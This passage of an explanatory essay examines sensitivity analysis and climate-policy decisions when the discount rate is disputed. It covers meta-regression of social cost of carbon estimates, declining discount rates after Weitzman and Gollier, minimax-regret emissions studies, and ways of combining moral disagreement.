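Miftakhova (2020), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Optimal Climate Policies*, argues that only varying all the inputs gives a trustworthy picture of a model's uncertainty. The examples above support this when parameters interact. But if a decision has one disputed parameter and a known switching value, the larger analysis adds little.

### Time preference across 446 papers

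Another approach is to compare published results from different researchers. *Meta-emulation* (Tol, 2025) used 14,152 estimates of the social cost of carbon from 446 papers. It applied quantile regression, which separately estimates how an assumption shifts the low, middle and high estimates. The table gives the changes in dollars per tonne of carbon.

| Change in assumption | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
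|---|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference one percentage point higher | −$11 | −$66 | −$329 |
| Damage at 2.5°C of warming higher by 1% of output | +$1 | +$20 | +$122 |

A tonne of carbon makes about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the median effect of time preference is about $18 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and the effect at the 95th percentile is about $90. Time preference matters most for the highest estimates because they depend most on the distant future, which is also the most uncertain period. The choice of time preference therefore matters more to a government that wants to insure against the worst outcomes than to one that relies on a middle estimate.

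An earlier regression in *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon* (2024) put the effect of one point at $112 per tonne of carbon. This is larger than the effect on the median, possibly because the very high estimates pull an average up more than a median.

Tol then estimated what the literature would have found if its average time preference had matched that of surveyed experts. Tol multiplied the difference between the two averages by the effect of a one-point change. With one survey, the median rises by $21, which implies that the papers assumed a rate about 0.3 points higher than the experts did. With a second, smaller survey, it rises by $56. Tol notes that both surveys are small and unrepresentative.

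Whether a change of this size affects a decision depends on the cost of the measure being considered. If a government lowers the value it places on a tonne of carbon dioxide from $60 to $42, the change affects only measures that cost between $42 and $60 a tonne. The government would still carry out cheaper measures and reject more expensive ones.

The figures describe a pattern across papers that also differ in many other ways, so they aren't predictions for any one model. They are also calculated as if each extra percentage point had the same effect, but the effect is evidently much larger at low rates. In the runs by Smith and colleagues, lowering the near-term discount rate from 3.1% to 1.4% added about $410 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and lowering it from 1.4% to 0.6% added another $1,320.

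### Testing the target

All these methods vary the numbers in an objective but keep its target. An analyst can test the target by ranking the same options under other proxies. The table shows this test for three plans for the online service, assuming trust falls by 10% a week without upkeep.

| Measure | 5 hours content, 3 upkeep, 2 idle | 7 hours content, 3 upkeep | 10 hours content |
|---|---|---|---|
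| Hours of content per week | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| Earnings in the first week | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| Earnings over 52 weeks | 260 | 364 | 100 |
| Trust after 52 weeks | 100% | 100% | under 1% |

The second plan is at least as good as the first by every measure, so the owner can put the idle hours to work without deciding which measure is right. The choice between the second plan and the third depends entirely on the measure, so the owner knows to investigate what happens to trust.

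Agreement between proxies is reassuring only if they leave out different things. The first two measures agree perfectly but are both wrong about the year as a whole, because neither includes the loss of trust. Anderson and colleagues found a similar overlap in DICE. They ranked the inputs by their influence on each of several results, then calculated the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order. The correlation was 0.96 for the social cost of carbon and the best carbon tax, so testing the second after the first adds little information. For temperature and total wellbeing, it was only 0.55. *Identifying parametric controls and dependencies in integrated assessment models* also reports that the ranking of DICE's parameters changes with the measure of cost, the date and the emissions strategy.

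Re-ranking works only with measures someone has thought of and can calculate. A company can also keep a random sample of its users on the old version after launching a new one, and compare the two groups for a year or more. The comparison has to last longer when harm builds up slowly. If trust falls by 10% a week, the plan without upkeep falls behind in total earnings in week 9. At 5% it takes until week 16, and at 3% until week 27.

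The sample also has to be large. Suppose the standard deviation of people's use of a service is about equal to the average. Detecting a 1% change in average use then takes a sample of about 40,000 people, and a 0.1% change takes about 4 million. One drawback of the method is that those people go without any improvements for the whole period.

A long comparison can still miss harm that reaches both groups. If a news site stops correcting errors for most of its readers, its reputation may also suffer among the few who still see corrections. The two groups then look alike even though the whole service is declining. The company can partly guard against this by drawing the two groups from different cities or countries, so that readers in one group are less likely to hear about the other's experience.

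### Effects missing from the model

Recalculating a model's results cannot reveal an effect that the model leaves out. Suppose the owner's model of the online service has no variable for trust, which is equivalent to setting d to zero. The formula then gives γ* = 1, so dropping upkeep is better at every discount factor below 1. A scan finds no change of plan, and a Sobol index has no variance in the decision to apportion. The owner would conclude that the decision is completely secure, but only because the model omits trust, which is the reason to choose upkeep.

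Climate models have the same weakness. The preliminary results by Friedl and colleagues leave out tipping points, which are changes that cannot be reversed once they start, such as the collapse of an ice sheet. Tipping points therefore could not have contributed to the variance in those results. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) describes a 2016 study in which adding five interacting tipping risks to a climate-economy model raised the initial social cost of carbon nearly eightfold.

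Comparing several models helps somewhat, because one may include an effect that another omits. Cai cites a comparison of six climate-economy models in which uncertainty about parameters mattered more than the choice of model. That is some reassurance about the differences between the six, but the comparison can't reveal an effect that all of them omit.

Observation can reveal an effect that nobody put in a model, if someone measures the right thing. A company that tracks complaints in its long-running sample may notice a loss of trust even if its planning model has no variable for trust. But waiting to observe the damage that carbon dioxide does over centuries would take too long, because the calculation is meant to guide decisions before that damage occurs.

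## Deciding when the right discount rate is disputed

A sensitivity test can show that a decision depends on the discount rate, but not which rate to use. Suppose a government can pay 10 now to avoid a loss of 200 in 100 years. The switching value is about 3% a year. An official who favours 1% values the avoided loss at 73.9 today and would pay, while one who favours 7% values it at 0.23 and would refuse.

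Informed people disagree by even more than this. In *Choosing the Future*, Millner and Heal (2021) used economists' answers to the survey by Drupp and colleagues to value a payoff of $1 million in 100 years. With growth of 2% a year, the payoff was worth the full $1 million today under one economist's answers and $2 under another's. Millner and Heal think much of this disagreement is in good faith and will persist despite any argument, so they look for ways to decide without first agreeing on a rate.

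### Averaging the discount factors

Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, argues for averaging the discount factors instead of the rates. If 1% and 7% are equally likely, the avoided loss is equally likely to be worth 73.9 or 0.23. The average is 37.1, so the government should pay. Averaging the rates gives 4%, at which the avoided loss is worth 4.0 and the government refuses to pay.

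If each possible rate r_j has probability p_j, the average weight of a result t years away and the single rate that gives the same weight are

$$A(t) = \sum_j p_j\,(1+r_j)^{-t}, \qquad R(t) = A(t)^{-1/t} - 1$$

| Delay | Weight at 1% | Weight at 7% | Average weight | Equivalent rate | Share of the average due to the 1% case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.990 | 0.935 | 0.962 | 3.9% | 51% |
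| 50 years | 0.608 | 0.034 | 0.321 | 2.3% | 95% |
| 100 years | 0.370 | 0.001 | 0.185 | 1.7% | 99.7% |
| 200 years | 0.137 | almost 0 | 0.068 | 1.35% | almost 100% |
| 400 years | 0.019 | almost 0 | 0.009 | 1.2% | almost 100% |

The equivalent rate falls over time because the weight at 7% soon shrinks to almost nothing. After a century, the average weight is about half the weight at 1%. Halving a weight has the same effect as 70 more years of discounting at 1%, so a result 100 years away counts as if it were 170 years away, which is equivalent to discounting at 1.7% a year. At 200 years, the extra 70 years are spread over a longer delay, so the equivalent rate is 1.35%. Weitzman proves that with any set of possible long-run rates, the equivalent rate for the far future approaches the lowest of them.

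The proof requires uncertainty that lasts. If the rate were randomly reset to 1% or 7% every year, high and low years would mostly cancel out and the equivalent rate would stay at 3.9% for every delay. Cropper, Freeman and colleagues, in *Declining Discount Rates*, report that two centuries of American interest rates suggest that changes persist. They also give an example of a planner who has no pure time preference, sets η at 2 and is uncertain only about whether consumption will grow by an average of 1% or 3% a year. The planner's discount rate falls from 3.8% today to 2% after 300 years.

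*The Weitzman Premium on the Social Cost of Carbon* (2025) finds that the discount rate falls more slowly when one averages over pure time preference and η separately than when one averages over a single combined rate. The combined rate is very low only if both parts are low, which is less common when people's views on the two are unrelated.

### The opposite answer from future values

*Gamma discounting and expected net future value* sets out a puzzle that the economist Christian Gollier pointed out in 2004. Instead of converting the later loss into today's money, the government can calculate what the 10 would be worth in 100 years if invested. At 1% it grows to 27, and at 7% it grows to 8,677. The average is 4,352, far more than the loss of 200, so the government should invest the money instead of paying. This method gives an equivalent rate of 6.3% over 100 years, and the rate rises towards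 the highest possible rate as the period lengthens.

The two calculations use the same probabilities and interest rates but lead to opposite decisions. Gollier and Weitzman (2010), in *How Should the Distant Future be Discounted When Discount Rates are Uncertain?*, trace the conflict to a difference in the value of money between the two cases. People who have saved as much as they want to are indifferent between one more dollar today and what that dollar would grow to. They therefore value $1 today the same as $868 in 100 years in the 7% case, but the same as only $2.70 in 100 years in the 1% case.

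A plain average of future sums ignores this difference. In the example, paying leaves people in 100 years better off by 173 in the 1% case and worse off by 8,477 in the 7% case. Dividing the first figure by 2.70 and the second by 868 gives a gain of 63.9 and a loss of 9.8, the same as in the present-value calculation, so the government should pay. This calculation assumes that a dollar today is worth the same in both cases. Where it isn't, Gollier and Weitzman adjust the probabilities for risk, and the two methods again agree. Gollier and Weitzman conclude that the long-run rate should decline towards its lowest possible value.

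Freeman (2010), in *Yes, we should discount the far-distant future at its lowest possible rate*, reaches the same conclusion by proving that the future-value method can reject projects that would raise expected wellbeing. Szekeres (2015), in *When Should the Distant Future Not Be Discounted at Increasing Discount Rates?*, disagrees and calls governments' use of declining rates misguided. The future-value method would suit a trustee who had to leave a fund untouched for a century and cared only about its average size at the end. Few governments are in that position, and most of that average comes from a case in which the recipients are already rich.

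Britain, France, Norway and Denmark had all adopted declining rates by 2014. The French schedule of 2005 used 4% for the first 30 years and 2% after that, which made a benefit of €1 billion in 100 years worth €77 million today, compared with €20 million at a constant 4%. The exact schedule is partly a matter of judgement. Britain took its rate of decline from a study of American government bonds, and Cropper and colleagues warn that some plausible statistical models give a rate that hardly falls, while others give a rate that falls a long way.

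### Minimising the greatest regret

Averaging requires a probability for each rate, and people who disagree about the rate may also disagree about the probabilities. Minimax regret doesn't need these probabilities. The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best choice would have been, given the true state of things. The rule is to choose the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest.

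| | Regret if 1% is right | Regret if 7% is right | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 10 now | 0 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Refuse | 63.9 | 0 | 63.9 |

The rule therefore says to pay. Averaging agrees as long as the 1% rate has a probability of at least 13%.

DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, applied the rule to emissions.

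1. They took six climate models and seven discount rates, from 1% to 7%, which gave 42 possible states of the world.
2. For each state, they calculated the path of emissions cuts that minimises the total discounted cost of the cuts and of the damage from warming. They added a policy of no cuts, for 43 policies in all.
3. They calculated the regret of every policy in every state and picked the policy with the smallest maximum.

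They repeated this for nine combinations of assumptions about the cost of emissions cuts and the size of climate damage. Every time, the rule picked a policy designed for a 2% discount rate. In seven of the nine, that policy kept peak warming below 2°C even under the most sensitive of the six climate models.

The next table gives the greatest regret, in the model's cost units, for policies designed for one climate model and several discount rates. It uses the middle assumptions about cost and damage.

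| Discount rate the policy is designed for | Greatest regret |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.51 |
| 2% | 0.27 |
| 3% | 0.92 |
| 5% | 2.85 |
| 7% | 5.13 |
| No cuts | 44.20 |

The 1% policy does worst if the right rate is 3% and the climate is the least sensitive of the six, because it spends too much on emissions cuts. The policies for 3% and above do worst if the right rate is 1% and the climate is the most sensitive, and their mistakes are much larger.

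Part of that gap comes from the assumed future without climate policy. For that future, DeCanio and colleagues used a scenario with very high emissions, in which one of the climate models projects 14.7°C of eventual warming. They acknowledge that this baseline is highly uncertain. A milder one would reduce the regret from doing too little.

### Which rates to admit, and how to compare regrets

The recommendation of 2% also depends on which rates are on the list. In the published regrets for the middle assumptions, removing the 1% rate changes the choice to a policy designed for 3%, though the best 2% policy comes close. Some economists and philosophers defend a rate of zero, which DeCanio and colleagues left out because their problem has no solution at zero. They used 1% as an approximation. This mathematical reason for leaving out zero doesn't show that zero is wrong.

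Averaging has the same weakness. If the lowest rate in the example is 3% instead of 1%, the avoided loss is worth 10.4 at the lowest rate and 0.23 at the highest, and the decision under both rules is to refuse.

A deeper objection is that regrets calculated at different discount rates may not be comparable. The table for the small example gives both regrets in today's money. In money 100 years from now, refusing causes a regret of 173 if 1% is right, while paying causes a regret of 8,477 if 7% is right. Under the same rule, the choice is then to refuse.

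One could instead put the two views on a common scale. Millner and Heal do something like this when they combine theories of social welfare, choosing weights so that each theory contributes equally when wellbeing is constant over time. An income of 1 a year forever, starting now, is worth 101 at a 1% discount rate and 15.3 at 7%. Dividing each regret by the income's value at the same rate gives 0.633 for refusing and 0.639 for paying, so the two options are almost tied.

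The best defence of using today's money is that the government would bear the cost today, and both officials agree on what 10 is worth now. That makes today's money the natural unit for a spending decision, but someone who thinks the method gives low rates too much influence has no reason to accept it. DeCanio and colleagues offer a more practical defence. Calculating regrets lets people with different values see how each policy looks from their own point of view, and they may all accept a policy that none of them finds very bad.

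### Emissions paths under 100 models

Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, applied minimax regret to a wider range of models but used a single discounting assumption. They built 100 models by combining five scenarios for population and the economy, two climate models, two assumptions about when the world can start removing more carbon dioxide than it emits, and five estimates of the damage from warming. They calculated the best emissions path for each model and tested each path in all 100 models.

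The path with the smallest maximum regret reaches net-zero carbon dioxide emissions in 2050. Its peak warming averages 2.2°C and ranges from 1.8°C to 2.6°C. Across all 10,000 combinations of path and model, peak warming reaches up to 5°C.

The main reason for the fast cuts is that emitting too much causes more regret than emitting too little. Rennels and colleagues compared paths about 500 billion tonnes of carbon above and below the best total, a gap of roughly 50 years of fossil fuel emissions at the 2022 rate. Average regret was about four times as high for the paths that emitted too much, and maximum regret was about 15 times as high. The worst cases came mostly from an estimate in which warming slows economic growth permanently, so the losses compound.

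This estimate implied that, over several centuries, warming would make cold countries such as Finland thousands of times richer, so the researchers capped the gains at five times a country's normal output. The result therefore depends on which models they included, much as the 2022 result depends on the choice of discount rates. Their models also account for little of the uncertainty in the cost of cutting emissions. If cuts could prove far more expensive than expected, cutting too fast would cause more regret.

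A policy that gives all 100 models equal probability and maximises average welfare reaches net zero nearly thirty years later. Rennels and colleagues attribute this gap to the switch from expected welfare to aversion to regret. But the path they found with the lowest average regret also reaches net zero in 2050. Since regret here is a difference in welfare, that path must also have the highest average welfare of the 100 paths. Aversion to regret therefore can't explain the whole gap. Some of it may arise because the later path came from a separate optimisation and was not one of the 100.

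Rennels and colleagues set pure time preference at 0.5% and η at 1, then repeated the analysis with 1% and 1.5. With growth of 2% a year, this raises the discount rate from 2.5% to 4%. Most individual paths became slower, but the path with the smallest maximum regret was still a fast one, and emitting too much still caused more regret than emitting too little. They expect that a high enough rate would weaken this result by reducing the present value of the worst damages. Because they tested only these two settings, their study is better evidence about how to decide when models are doubtful than when discount rates are disputed.

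### Moral disagreement as uncertainty

Weitzman's probabilities concern the future return on capital, a fact that people in 2126 will be able to look up. Applying his method to a moral dispute, such as whether pure time preference should be zero, needs a separate justification because they won't be able to look up the answer.

DeCanio and colleagues describe two cases. In the first, a planner wants to follow the population's values but doesn't know what they are, which is ordinary uncertainty about a fact. In the second, people know their values but disagree. The planner can still use minimax regret as a compromise, because it limits how bad the policy looks to the people who like it least. They concede that the second case departs further from normal decision theory, and that one might have to treat it as a political contest instead.

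The difference between facts and values matters over time. Suppose a government gives equal weight to people who favour a 1% discount rate and people who favour 7%. Millner and Heal show that it can stick to its plans only if it shifts weight towards the 1% view at a particular rate. After 50 years, that view would need 95% of the weight, the same share as in the table of averages, even if nobody had changed their mind. If the government kept the weights equal, it would keep revising its plans. Millner and Heal don't regard this as a fatal flaw, since they see no reason why generations decades apart should agree.

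Someone can also be unsure which moral view is right, and then the weights are the probabilities they give to each view. In the example, a person who gave the 1% view only a 15% chance of being right should still pay, because much more is at stake if it is right. This reasoning can go too far, because the policy can end up depending on the most demanding view, however unlikely the person thinks it is. In the model of *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting*, even a tiny probability that pure time preference is close to zero makes the expected damage from warming grow without limit.

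Voting prevents that, because an extreme view counts for only one vote. The median rate in the survey of economists was 2%, so a majority would vote to pay the 10. But voting doesn't account for how much each side stands to lose, and the people who would suffer the loss in 100 years can't vote.

Millner and Heal describe two other ways of combining views. In the first, each planner keeps their own view but accepts that they may later change their mind, and gives some weight to what their future self would want. These planners agree on the rate for the very distant future, however much they differ at the start. A chance of changing their minds about once in 40 years is enough to reduce their disagreement substantially over a century or two.

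The second counts the preferences of future generations along with those of people alive today. Someone living in 2126 will give 2126 full weight, so counting that person adds to the weight that today's people already give that year. Under certain conditions, a consistent planner must therefore use a lower discount rate than anyone in any generation. *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (2024) proposes a cautious rule for combining experts' rates. With this rule, a decision maker who respects any preference that all the experts share can consider only the rates those experts recommend. Whether a government may use a rate below all those recommended therefore depends on whether it consults only living people.

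### Who should choose the range

In the example, the decision depends heavily on the lowest rate in the range and hardly at all on the highest. However high the right rate is, the government's regret from paying can't exceed the 10 it spent. With 7% as the highest rate, under minimax regret the government should pay only if the range includes a rate below about 2.3%. Whoever sets the lowest rate can therefore determine the decision without appearing to.

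DeCanio and colleagues took their range from the rates economists commonly use. Like the survey of economists, that range can't settle the ethical part of the question. Even the technical part is unsettled at the low end. Fries (2020), in *Non-Linear Discounting and Default Compensation*, argues that the rate for very large damages may be negative, since the world can't default on repairing them and would have to pay extra to be sure of having the money.

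Britain and France set their discount rate schedules through discussions between experts and officials, and Cropper and colleagues recommended the same for the United States. It makes sense for experts to estimate growth and returns, and for an elected government to decide which ethical views to admit and publish its reasons. Millner and Heal cite the philosopher Amartya Sen, who holds that several conflicting views, but not all, can survive public scrutiny. A government could therefore exclude a rate that nobody can defend in public, but not one that is merely inconvenient. It should also publish the threshold, 2.3% in this case, so that people can see which part of the range determines the decision and debate that part.
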